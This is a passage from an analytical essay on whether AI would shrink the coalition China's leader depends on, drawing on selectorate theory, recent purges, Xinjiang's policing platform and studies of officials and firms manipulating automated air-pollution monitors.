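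Automating an army would probably take a leader several years, because he would have to order equipment, test it and train people to use it. The generals would see what was coming. If they expected their chances of a successful coup to shrink each year, they would have a reason to act early. This is an inference from the model. The leader could try to reassure the generals by presenting the machines as help for their soldiers, but they might not believe him, since he would have an incentive to say this even if he planned to drop them.

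The theory also predicts that a Chinese leader who needed fewer people would spend less on public services, which would hurt people outside the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader who can spend $1,000 either on private rewards or on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. Ten supporters would prefer the private rewards, which come to $100 each, but a hundred supporters would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good. The prediction is weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because Gallagher and Hanson's main evidence against the theory is China's growth and its investment in schools and roads.

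### Why automating clerks may not shrink the coalition

If Beijing replaced every clerk in the county tax offices with AI, the winning coalition (W) would stay the same size, because none of those clerks could have helped remove Xi.

Replacing officials outside the elite could even benefit the elite supporters the leader depends on. Suppose automation cut wage costs enough to raise the leader's available budget from 100 units to 110. A challenger would have the same larger budget to offer, so the leader would have to pay his 103 supporters 20.1 units in total instead of 18.3. He would keep most of the saving, but part of it would go to the elite. The same applies if AI raises tax revenue by making the economy more productive.

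Automation would reduce W only if it took away someone's power to bring the leader down. The commander of a unit near the leadership compound might lose that power if machines could guard the compound regardless of the orders he gave his troops. But better statistical software would not take away a Central Committee member's vote.

AI could also make supporters easier to replace without reducing the number a leader needs. If it made officials' jobs quicker to learn, he would have more people to choose from. If the number of people with a chance of joining the coalition doubled from 205 to 410, the leader would pay his 103 supporters 12.9 instead of 18.3. He would still fall if enough of them defected together.

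### What purges reveal

Xi's recent purges fit this distinction. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. According to *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than a hundred senior officers have lost their posts or disappeared from view since 2022. In November the authorities opened a formal investigation of Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Tatlow and Feng wonder whether Xi is removing possible challengers before next year's Party congress, but they say no outsider knows the reason.

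The purges show that Xi could remove these men and remain in power, but not that he now needs fewer people. The next Party secretary of Shanghai will run the same city, and if he also joins the Politburo, his support will presumably matter about as much as Chen's did. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use "purge" more narrowly than usual, to mean a permanent reduction in the size of the coalition.

The removals in January left only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, on the Central Military Commission. The empty seats might mean that Xi needs the support of fewer generals than before, or that he has not found people he trusts to fill them. Officers outside the commission also command troops and could refuse to move them, so its size is weak evidence of how many officers' support he needs.

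A leader can use one ally to remove another and then get rid of the first. An online essay in the *Journal of Democracy* describes how Mao Zedong let Gao Gang, an early Party leader, attack the network of Liu Shaoqi, whose influence was growing. Liu fought back by exposing Gao's ambitions, and Mao dropped Gao. Years later, Mao purged Liu too. The essay suggests that Xi probably let two of his protégés, He Weidong and Miao Hua, go after Zhang Youxia's network similarly. Mao and Xi could use these men for a time without having to manage with a smaller coalition.

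### When allies can no longer rebel

In selectorate theory, supporters threaten to join a rival who offers them more. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* focuses more on allies who threaten a coup to stop a dictator from taking their power. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that politburos and governing councils restrain a ruler only while that threat is credible. Once power shifts far enough towards him, he abandons these institutions.

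AI that detected plots would weaken the threat of rebellion and make access to information less equal. Politburo meetings let the members and the leader observe each other, whereas a system that reads officials' messages would presumably report only to the leader or to the agency running it. Applying Svolik's account to AI in this way is an inference, but it suggests a lasting loss of power that the formula doesn't capture. In the formula, what supporters receive falls when p falls and rises again if p does. In Svolik's account, a leader could use a few years of better surveillance to take over his allies' commands and dismiss their friends. If the allies later learned how to evade the system, they might no longer have the means to rebel.

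### Choosing people too weak to rebel

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows how large the coalition is and how likely a plot is to succeed. Félix, Duarte and colleagues object in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that most economic models of autocracy leave out what the dictator, his supporters and his opponents do not know. They also think researchers still lack a full theory of how AI affects an autocrat's survival.

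Victor Shih's account of Chinese politics in *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) starts from a dictator's ignorance of how much power his colleagues have. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (2022), he explains that everyone in a one-party state claims to be on the same side, so the dictator cannot tell how powerful they are until they fight him, when it may be too late. He can promote people who have been loyal, but a loyal lieutenant with a large network may become dangerous. Or he can appoint people too weak to challenge him, such as junior officials with few connections or senior ones whose past mistakes make them easy to accuse.

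Shih's main example is the Politburo after 1971, when Mao's designated successor, Lin Biao, fell from power. That Politburo contained inexperienced radicals, veterans of an army with a tainted political history and a few older leaders with little formal power. Mao's health and mind were failing, but none of these people were in a position to organise a challenge to him. In terms of the formula, he had lowered p without any new technology.

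A coalition of weak officials governs badly. Its members carry out the leader's policies even when the results are terrible, and they have little reason or ability to strengthen the Party's institutions. A dictator may also need capable people in a crisis. In a game-theoretic model by Shih and colleagues including Mingxing Liu of Peking University, dictators tolerate threatening lieutenants because the lieutenants' skill helps the regime survive shocks. The lieutenants use the opportunity to build their own power bases, which can lead to purges, coups or civil war.

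This may be where AI would make the most difference to a leader's choice of supporters. If AI could supply the planning and analysis he now needs from a brilliant but dangerous lieutenant, he could appoint a mediocre one at less risk. He would depend on the same number of people, but each would have less chance of removing him. Neither Shih nor Liu makes this argument about AI, and it applies only to skills that a machine can replace. A general who can hold an army together during a war has the troops' respect as well as a good plan, and that respect also makes him dangerous. Weak officials would also be unlikely to tell the leader when the AI's advice was failing.

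In 2022, Shih did not think Xi had clearly adopted this strategy. Three members of the new Politburo Standing Committee were his former secretaries, and two others had deep family ties to him. Shih considered only one member, Wang Huning, weak, because he had spent most of his career as a policy thinker and had few connections. But Shih warned that fighting among Xi's followers could lead to more purges and the promotion of younger, weaker officials. The purges since then are consistent with the first part of that warning, but the second part will depend on whom Xi chooses as replacements.

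Shih also doubts that institutions can remove the danger at the top. In *Conclusion and the Future of the Chinese Communist Party*, the last chapter of his book, he argues that one-party states give so much power to a few people that an official just below them may risk everything to move up. The formula supports this concern. The leader keeps 81.7 units after paying 103 supporters and 89.5 after paying ten, so needing fewer supporters also makes his job a larger prize for anyone who can take it.

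### A new elite from the AI industry

AI could affect the coalition by making new people rich and influential, even if it replaced no officials. José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, points out in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that when a new source of wealth appears, a dictator can bring in new allies and weaken the old ones. He thinks China is probably the most relevant case. One of Xi's closest allies heads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, and the state has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent technology entrepreneurs. If these firms produce an elite whose success depends on the leader, he could turn to it for support when established officials resist him.

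In the formula, these people would add to S, the pool from which Xi can choose supporters, so he could keep his existing supporters loyal with smaller rewards even if W did not change. This works only if the newcomers could provide what an existing supporter does. The head of an AI company might replace a minister who advises on industrial policy, but loyalty and wealth alone would not enable him to replace a general.

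Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this will go. His earlier research on economic liberalisation suggests that old elites may resist it. He found that opening the economy often threatened party and military insiders by empowering business people and opposition leaders. Where the insiders were strong, rulers tried to keep their support by repressing the outsiders. Mexico's presidents, for example, compensated the party elite for economic reforms by cracking down on opponents they had long tolerated. If China's generals and provincial secretaries are still strong enough to frighten Xi, the same reasoning suggests they could make him restrain the new AI elite. If they are weak, he can promote the new elite freely, but he also needs its help against them less.

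## The case that AI changes whom the leader depends on

People other than the heads of AI companies could also gain influence from automation. Every automated system has *operators*, the people and firms that build, run or maintain it, or supply its data. A leader who replaces a county official's judgement with such a system has to rely on its operators instead. So even if AI does much of what officials do today, the leader may be no freer.

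### From an electricity meter to a knock on the door

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang, in China's far west, gives an idea of who these operators are. It combines data about residents and flags some of them as suspicious, and it has helped the authorities detain Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the phone app that officials used with the platform, which researchers obtained and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered. The app dated from November 2017, so the evidence is old. The researchers also had no password for it, so they learned more about what the authorities asked officials to do than about what officials did. Human Rights Watch considered the platform's basic design similar to that of systems police were planning and introducing across China.

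The platform looked for unusually high electricity use, among other things. The app shows what officials had to do about such a case, but what each person involved could withhold, distort or sell is inferred from the work they did.

Long before any alert, officials visited homes and typed in residents' details, including the colour of their car and their height in centimetres. An official could leave out a friend, invent answers to finish sooner, or take money to overlook a lodger. The authorities could train a replacement for one official in days, but replacing all of them at once would be much harder, because the local government wanted data from "everyone in every household".

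Someone also had to set the threshold for how much electricity was too much. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian, predicts that local authorities will suppress alerts when Beijing demands stability and inflate threats when it demands vigilance. Whoever sets the threshold can do either by raising or lowering it. Almost anyone could take over that task, but a newcomer would not know how many households a small change would add to the list, and would probably have to ask the company that built the system.

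People with the right access may be able to change individual results without changing the threshold. During the pandemic, China gave residents a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel. When a corruption scandal led to a run on rural banks in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. A system meant for disease control had given these officials a new power, which they used for their own purposes.

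A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the Xinjiang platform, and the app's developer belonged to the same group when it wrote the software. In 2017, with the platform already in use, the group sold the developer to another company and kept a stake of nearly 40 percent. Engineers at such companies could delay a repair, hide a fault, or copy the database and sell it. Their managers have a reason to exaggerate the system's accuracy, and Anastasopoulos and Lian list such exaggeration among the ways an autocrat's data become distorted. The engineers are the hardest people in the chain to replace. The Party can quickly dismiss the head of a state-owned company, but his successor would need the same engineers.

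Once the platform had flagged the household, an official had to decide what to do about it. The platform generated lists of people for officials to evaluate for detention. A reviewer could clear a name as a favour, or approve every name for detention so that nobody could blame him for missing a terrorist. When a system searches a whole population for a few dissidents, false alarms greatly outnumber real threats and reviewers fall behind. They have to choose which alerts to open first, and an alert about a well-connected person could wait for months. A replacement police analyst could learn the job fairly quickly, but would face the same backlog.

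Finally, an officer went to the house to ask about the electricity. He could accept a poor explanation, demand a bribe or make the family's life miserable. He and the official who collected the data were each easy to replace, but the groups they belonged to were not. According to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the Party's control of society still rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. Officers also reported what they found through the app, which supplied data for later decisions.

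The app strengthened supervisors' control over these officials by scoring their performance and letting supervisors assign and check their work. This supports the moderate claim that AI makes officials easier to watch. But a score based on completed tasks would expose an officer who never made a visit more easily than one who made it and lied about what they found. Supervisors also had to trust the people who decided what the platform should look for and the company whose software calculated the scores.

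### AI that confirms a ruler's mistakes

Even if every operator is honest, the data may mislead the leader. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that AI could make autocrats worse informed. They were responding to a common view, which the historian Yuval Harari had helped popularise, that AI favours tyranny because it lets a government process all its information in one place.

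Their argument begins with how governments find out whether their policies worked. Voters, journalists and opposition parties tell a democratic government about its failures, often unfairly and sometimes wrongly. An autocrat has silenced most of these critics, so he relies on reports and statistics from officials whose careers depend on what they show. A machine-learning system trained on these figures will learn their errors. The government then acts on the system's output, and those actions produce the next round of data.

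In policing, this can become self-reinforcing. If a system learns from arrest records, it will direct officers to groups that the police already distrust. The officers make more arrests there, and the new records seem to prove the system right. Members of these groups can protest or sue with some chance of success in a democracy, but they mostly can't in an autocracy, where officials who share the system's bias have no reason to notice it. The leader's beliefs also influence the system's goals, so the results he sees may reflect his own prejudices.

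The essay's main Chinese example supports only part of this. Xi credited big data and AI with helping to end rural poverty. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved people from rural homes into city apartments to improve the poverty figures, and some of these people became poor again. This is good evidence that officials will manipulate a number Beijing cares about and that technology did not stop them, but it does not show an AI system making the error worse over time.

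Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, conceded that the essay's arguments were "plausibility claims" and pointed to a better test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and scored them with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. The model was less accurate because people had learned to censor themselves. Training it on more Weibo posts barely improved its accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because people there wrote things they would not risk on Weibo.

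In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The more a government represses people, the less their behaviour reveals and the less an AI system can learn from it. The Twitter result also means Chinese censors could come to depend on foreign platforms they do not control. Those platforms are also a limited source, because people on Weibo and WeChat use coded language that may not resemble anything on Twitter (Carnegie Endowment commentary, 2026).

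Yang studied what the public posts, so applying his result to officials is an inference, but it seems reasonable because cadres who know that a system reads their messages will also write more carefully. Very few officials have ever plotted against a general secretary, and those who did presumably avoided discussing it in writing, so there is little data for training a system to detect plots. The problem is smaller for actions that leave a record even when people are afraid, such as bank transfers or property purchases.

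In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi discuss officials directly and are less confident about who would win. If senior Party figures used a language model to assess their subordinates, the subordinates would try to influence the text it was given. A provincial secretary, for example, could have his staff write internal documents that made him look good. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI might still increase the centre's power, and they think the outcome will depend on the details of the technology and on how people respond to it.

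They also describe a use of AI that could create a new kind of influential operator. Beijing issues broad doctrines, such as the "dual circulation" economic strategy, and leaves lower officials to work out what they mean in practice. A language model could explain in detail how the strategy applies to manufacturers of ball bearings, even if no senior leader had ever considered the matter. Officials everywhere might then follow its answer. Whoever trained the model would in effect be making policy for the ball-bearing industry, and the leader could not read enough of the model's answers to know what policies were being attributed to him.

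Such a model could be especially misleading on subjects the Party avoids. Chinese developers already train models not to answer directly about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Farrell and Shalizi worry that a model trained to stay within the official line would help officials coordinate but hide problems that contradicted that line. To find those problems, the leader would still need people outside the system who were willing to tell him it was wrong.

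### Model settings as office work

China's government has tried to supervise the firms that run powerful algorithms, which also requires officials. Since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required major platforms to register recommendation systems that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Platforms must submit key details and a self-assessment, and update the filing when the system changes. The regulator published the first filings in August 2022, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Later rules for generative AI and synthetic media added identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions.

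A change that engineers once made on their own can now lead to a security review. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this mostly turns the choice between false alarms and missed threats into a matter of paperwork, even though it looks like central control. AI has created work for both the person in the company who has to propose a setting and the person at the regulator who has to accept or question it, and both may have to explain themselves if it goes wrong.

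The regulator also faces a principal-agent problem, because the company knows its system far better than the official who reads the filing. The political scientist Jennifer Pan describes the result in an interview with Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026). The government decides what is off limits, leaves companies to enforce it, and corrects their mistakes. Pan once asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket prices and opening times she wanted. Probably no one in Beijing ordered the deletion of tourist information. A company that fears punishment has good reason to delete too much, and the government relies on it to judge how much to delete.

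These rules show that the state has considerable power over AI companies, which need its permission and must accept its corrections. They are weaker evidence about the leader's own position, because the registry covers commercial platforms rather than systems that the police or the CCDI might use to watch officials. If those systems undergo similar reviews, the security agencies themselves presumably conduct them.

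### The security minister's request

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on the risks of AI in the internet regulator's magazine. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen warned that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours and that foreign spies were using it to collect secrets. He called for a platform to monitor AI security risks and give early warnings. He also wanted stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments and new laws on developing and using AI.

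Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, reads the article as a sign that the Party worries most about losing control of politics. Chen's list of risks also covers problems inside government. A summary on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), includes opaque algorithms, deliberately corrupted training data and uncertainty about who is responsible for automated decisions. Chen, who heads China's civilian intelligence service, is therefore worried about some of the same weak points that appear in the Xinjiang chain.

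If the leadership did what Chen asked, security agencies would gain staff, budgets and a say over which systems other departments could use. They would also gain less visible influence, because Xi would depend on them to tell him how dangerous AI was. The agencies would benefit from the threats they reported, and outsiders could hardly check their claims about foreign spies. This would be most awkward if Xi wanted to use an AI system to watch the security services and their own experts had to certify it as safe, because they could delay it or learn how to evade it.

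However, Chen's article is a request and doesn't show that his ministry has gained power. The *China Daily* account does not specify who would run the platform. The ministry also has competition from the Cyberspace Administration. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that an official there presented a separate list of five AI risks on 1 September. A leader can compare what the two agencies tell him. But Chen published in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, so the two may be cooperating on this, which would make each a weaker check on the other.

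### Automating the operators

But AI could do the operators' jobs too. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who also spoke to Truex, thinks machines might ease the principal-agent problem in surveillance because the government would rely less on people whose incentives differ from its own. Truex also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who shares Davidson and colleagues' worry that AI would carry out orders that humans refuse.

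Farrell and Shalizi discuss a more detailed version by Bullock, Hammond and Krier, who imagine a single AI system carrying out all of a bureaucracy's tasks. Farrell and Shalizi object that officials constantly choose between goals that have no common measure. In the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no calculation could settle how much of one was worth how much of the other. This objection is stronger for a democracy, where many people have a right to influence the choice, than for a dictator who only wants the system to choose as he would. Their doubts about how reliably language models reason are also a poor basis for long-term predictions, since models are improving quickly. But the dictator would still have to convey his preferences to the system, and somebody would have to check that its choices matched them.

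What would remain if AI took over each step in the Xinjiang chain? The answers here are inferences from the kind of access each job involves.

| Step | What could replace the person | Who would still have access |
|---|---|---|
| Entering data | Meters, cameras and direct transfers from banks and utilities | Technicians who install sensors; database administrators |
| Setting the threshold | A model that adjusts it to meet the leader's aims | Whoever can change those aims in the system |
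| Maintaining the model | AI agents that find and repair faults | Holders of administrator passwords; data-centre staff |
| Reviewing the alert | A second model that checks the first | Whoever runs the second model |
| Visiting the house | Travel bans and other remote penalties; perhaps robots later | Police officers now; later, whoever commands and repairs the robots |

Automation could remove most of the people who do the work at each step, but it is less effective at removing people with access to the systems. Local officials have tampered with automatic pollution monitors, so a sensor that replaces the official who typed in the data still needs somebody to guard it. A second AI system can check the first, but it has operators too, and so would a third.

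The chain could end with the leader if he alone held the passwords and the system maintained itself. He would then have to trust it completely, because he could not read its code, and any engineer he asked to inspect it would need access. He would also have to trust its builders not to have left a backdoor. So the reply works only if the leader can achieve the singular loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe and be sure that he has. Nothing rules this out in principle, but today's Chinese systems are far from it.

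Official thinking in China also points towards keeping people involved in decisions made with AI. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. That December, Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a *People's Daily* commentary, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), calling for audit trails and human backup for high-risk systems, and for assigning responsibility to specific posts. A provincial academic's commentary is not law, and "human control" does not specify which humans would have it. But if ministries followed Zhang's advice, they would have to create posts whose holders could stop or override a system.

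### Ten engineers or a thousand cadres

Suppose automation let the leader replace a thousand cadres with a system that ten engineers maintained. He could vet ten people far more thoroughly than a thousand, pay them well and have them followed. They would also have no troops and probably few political connections, much like the weak officials Shih thinks a frightened dictator prefers.

But each engineer could do far more damage than a cadre. Say that everyone has a 1 percent chance of turning against the leader in a given year, independently of everyone else. About ten of the thousand cadres would turn, but each handles only a thousandth of the work, so the leader would lose control of about 1 percent of it. If any one of the ten engineers could corrupt the whole system, the leader would have a nearly 10 percent chance of losing control of all of it.

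The leader could reduce this risk by requiring two engineers to approve every change. The chance that at least two of the ten would turn against him in the same year is about 0.4 percent. This assumes that they decide independently, but ten people who work together every day could persuade one another or share a grievance. He would also need another engineer who understood the code well enough to notice a conspiracy.

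The engineers who run the system would also be harder to replace than officials. Thousands of officials know how to run a county office, but perhaps only a few dozen people would know this system well enough to take it over. The selectorate model predicts that when a leader needs fewer supporters, each can demand more. The leader might also be tempted to choose engineers for their loyalty. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models how a dictator with more to lose puts loyalty ahead of competence and makes more mistakes as a result. A loyal but mediocre engineer might fail to notice that the system had stopped working.

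Whether ten engineers are safer for the leader than a thousand cadres depends largely on what the system does. If it processes tax returns, a disloyal engineer can cost the state money, but the leader will probably survive. If it detects plots among the generals, an engineer who deletes one alert could help bring him down. The leader would no longer need the thousand cadres to govern, but he would need the ten engineers to stay in office. Even engineers who did not want power could sell their silence to a general who did.

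The engineers would also have a boss. If they worked for the Ministry of State Security, the minister could tell them what to show the leader and dismiss anyone who refused. A cautious leader might therefore have the engineers report to him directly, or have rival agencies run separate systems and compare the results. With rival systems, he would need a second team of engineers, a second agency head, and someone he trusted to tell him which system was right when they disagreed.

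## Whether automatic reporting frees Beijing from local officials

China's best-measured attempt to bypass officials' reports is its automatic monitoring of air pollution. Until the early 2010s, city governments reported their own air pollution to Beijing. Automatic stations now send readings straight to the central government, and economists have compared those readings with satellite measurements to see how much influence local officials kept over them.

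The stations use sensors that measure particles in the air. Unlike AI, these can't read a document or compare conflicting accounts. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because satellites can measure it independently, which they can't do for something like a general's loyalty. But an AI system that ranked cities or flagged suspicious ones would still need data, and officials whose careers depended on the ranking would have the same reasons to interfere with it.

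### What happened when stations went online

Before automation, a city's environmental bureau collected air pollution readings and passed them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that these reports had greatly understated pollution. When stations began reporting automatically, their recorded levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by an average of 35 percent and stayed high.

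The researchers used regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at a known point. Connecting a monitoring station to a network does not make the air dirtier. If readings from just before and just after the day of connection differ sharply, after adjusting for weather and season, the likely explanation is that the reporting changed. They used news reports to find the exact date of the switch in 123 cities and ran 654 of these tests, one for each station.

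An earlier version of the paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), describes several checks. The stations kept the same equipment for measuring PM10, so better instruments cannot explain the jump. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities jumped around the same dates. Cities' choice of when to switch does not seem to explain the jump either, because it was larger in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline Beijing set (57 micrograms per cubic metre) than in the full sample (35), which includes cities that chose to switch earlier.

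The average PM10 reading after automation was 99.5 micrograms, so the old reports had understated the pollution by roughly a third. Officials could hide pollution by leaving out the dirtiest hours or writing down a lower number. They seem to have concentrated on PM10 because it affected their careers. It determined a city's score on the official air index more than 90 percent of the time. Readings of nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the score, rose by only 6 percent after automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

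The researchers also estimated the jump separately for 74 cities. It was statistically significant in 33 of them and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) concludes that manipulation was widespread, not confined to a few cities. Underreporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. The share of a city's officials convicted of corruption was a poor predictor of it, and the personal characteristics of the city's leaders explained less than its economy and air quality did. This suggests that Beijing gained more by changing how it received the data than it would have by looking for more honest mayors.

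Automation also let the central government compare stations with one another, so on this one subject it no longer had to rely on a city's own reports. If two neighbouring stations gave conflicting readings, the system raised an alert that officials in Beijing could investigate.

### Cleaner air around the monitors

City governments could no longer write down a lower number, but they knew where the stations were. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (2024), published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, Lin Yang, Yatang Lin, Jin Wang and Fangyuan Peng show that many of them focused on cleaning the air near the stations. After automation, satellite estimates of PM2.5, a finer kind of particle, were 3.2 percent lower close to the monitors than in unmonitored areas.

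*Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, a summary of the study by Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), reports that the satellite data covered the whole country from 2008 to 2017 and that "close" meant within 3 kilometres. Pollution in the two kinds of area had followed similar trends before automation, which makes it more likely that automation caused the gap. The effect on cities as a whole was too small to distinguish from zero.

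The researchers found 121 government documents from 72 cities that openly ordered measures specifically near the monitors, such as restricting traffic and coal or suppressing dust. Satellite heat readings showed that industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a station became about 10 percent less likely, compared with unmonitored areas. The air around stations also became more humid, which is consistent with workers spraying water there.

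Officials could no longer alter these readings, so they reduced pollution around the sensors instead. The readings were accurate for those areas, and people living nearby did breathe cleaner air. But Beijing judged a city by the average of its stations, which now represented the rest of the city less well. The gap between that average and pollution levels elsewhere was larger in cities that had falsified their data before automation, and in cities whose leaders had above-average chances of promotion.

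Officials would probably respond the same way to an AI system that scored them on fixed indicators, although this is an inference. The centre could make selective cleaning harder by using satellites or mobile monitors, as Yang and colleagues recommend. They also found less of it in provinces where residents took more part in environmental issues. People who live far from a monitor can tell that their air is still bad, but a government that discourages them from speaking up loses their help in checking its sensors.

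### Cities that hired the firms watching them

The automatic stations still needed people to maintain them, and at first the city environmental bureaus did this. Some cities sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the air intakes. They sometimes took it out when the readings fell suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose.

In 2016 Beijing took control of the stations from the cities. It lacked enough professional staff to run nearly 1,500 of them itself, so it paid six private firms to run them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) studies what happened after this change.

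The environment ministry had tried to prevent collusion. It divided the cities into 12 groups and gave two groups to each firm. A group typically included cities in several provinces, so that no firm would become too close to one set of local officials. The ministry also paid the running costs, so the firms did not depend on the cities for their fees.

However, the cities could offer the firms other business. Local environmental bureaus buy equipment and services for their own monitoring in industrial zones and less urban areas, and the six firms were major suppliers. Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts that these bureaus signed with the six firms between 2015 and 2018. They compared each city's contracts with the firm that ran its stations to its contracts with the other five, before and after the reform. This comparison keeps a general increase in spending on pollution monitoring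 from being mistaken for favouritism.

After the reform, the probability that a city gave its own monitor a contract in any one quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. There was no sign of such a preference in 2015. The rise was sudden, and it would probably have been more gradual if cities were only getting to know their new monitors and learning to trust their products.

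The increase came from cities whose leaders could still be promoted. City Party secretaries normally retire at 60, and an official needs at least three years left before retirement to be eligible for promotion. Cities whose secretary was 57 or younger at the National People's Congress in March 2018 gave more contracts to their monitors, but those with a secretary aged 58 or over did not.

After a city signed such a contract, the pollution its stations recorded fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, depending on the measure. Satellite readings of the same areas did not fall. Fisman and colleagues conclude that the cities and firms had an implicit understanding that the firms would provide lower readings in return for business.

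Nobody has produced a record of such a deal, and the researchers did not catch anyone tampering with a sensor. Pollution readings did not rise before the contracts, as they should have if firms had been extorting cities by keeping readings high until they got one. The one operating contract the researchers could obtain listed no equipment made by the six firms, which suggests that cities were not buying from them to match existing stations. The drop in readings was smaller in rainy periods, when spraying water would make less difference because rain had already washed particles out of the air. The evidence is circumstantial, but an innocent explanation would have to account for both the satellite data and the contracts.

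The contracts may also have limited the improvement in China's air. Among cities that started with more pollution, satellite-measured PM2.5 fell by about 0.56 micrograms less in those that had hired their monitor. A separate study estimated that real-time monitoring reduced PM2.5 by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms overall. By this comparison, collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the improvement in the cities where it occurred, with anything above 100 percent meaning that they lost more than the whole gain. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies and the cities that signed these contracts may have differed in other ways.

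Automation still improved Beijing's information. The old reports had hidden about a third of the PM10 pollution, while the later distortion was 5 percent at most and affected only cities that hired the firms that monitored them. These were 39 percent of the cities that bought anything from the six firms. A fairly small distortion could cancel out the improvement in the air because that improvement was also small.

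City environmental bureaus also kept the power to decide whom to fine, so Beijing would have relied on them even if the sensors had been perfect. After a city hired its monitor, its bureau became less likely to penalise factories within 15 kilometres of a station for air pollution, compared with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Penalties for water and noise pollution did not shift in this way. The nearby factories were on average almost twice as large by assets and emitted more, so the city was going easier on the businesses that mattered most to its economy.

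Beijing could have banned the six firms from selling anything to the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues suggest that it held back because a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding. Their data end in 2018, so Beijing may have closed this loophole since then. The loophole existed because somebody had to maintain the stations, and the operators who replaced the city bureaus wanted the cities' business.

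### Complaints that stop at the prefecture

A leader can also learn about officials from the people they govern. Chinese citizens complain to the authorities by telephone, in person and online, and they have little reason to protect a corrupt mayor. But many of these complaints reach senior leaders only through officials who have reason to protect the mayor.

*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) examines emails leaked from the propaganda department of one prefecture, the level of government between a county and a province. The department monitored online complaints and wrote reports about those that were causing public anger. It sent some reports to the province and kept others inside the prefecture, so the emails show which reports the province did not receive.

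Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 separate complaints. Whether it passed one on depended on whom it accused.

| Complaint | Recorded | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

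A county counted as having ties if at least two of the prefecture's leaders had been born or had worked there. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for other differences between complaints, such as tone and whether they affected more than one household. Complaints on behalf of a group were much less likely to reach the province than those about an individual, although the province would presumably most want to know about grievances that many people share.

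The propaganda department had little reason to be candid, because the prefecture's top leaders, not the province, decided whether its head got promoted. The six monitoring firms were in a similar position, since they worked for Beijing but could earn more by pleasing a city. The department also had no need to lie. It forwarded real complaints and left out the rest, which was less risky than inventing a statistic because it could still claim to be reporting regularly.

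The study covers only one reporting channel, so provincial leaders might have learned about the missing complaints by telephone or from another agency. It also covers only one prefecture, but that prefecture was not unusually rich, poor or corrupt, and Pan and Chen found that leaders in most of the other prefectures they sampled had similar reasons to seek promotion.

Most of the missing complaints were still online. The prefecture deleted criticism from websites it managed, but people had posted much more on sites it could not censor. Anyone in the provincial capital could have read those posts, given enough time. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding three years of strikes among the relevant Weibo posts would take 2,080 hours of work. At the time, the central government was building a system to extract such information from social media, but planned to extend it only down to prefectures.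 Governments would still have relied largely on reports for news of the counties and townships below.

### What language models could add

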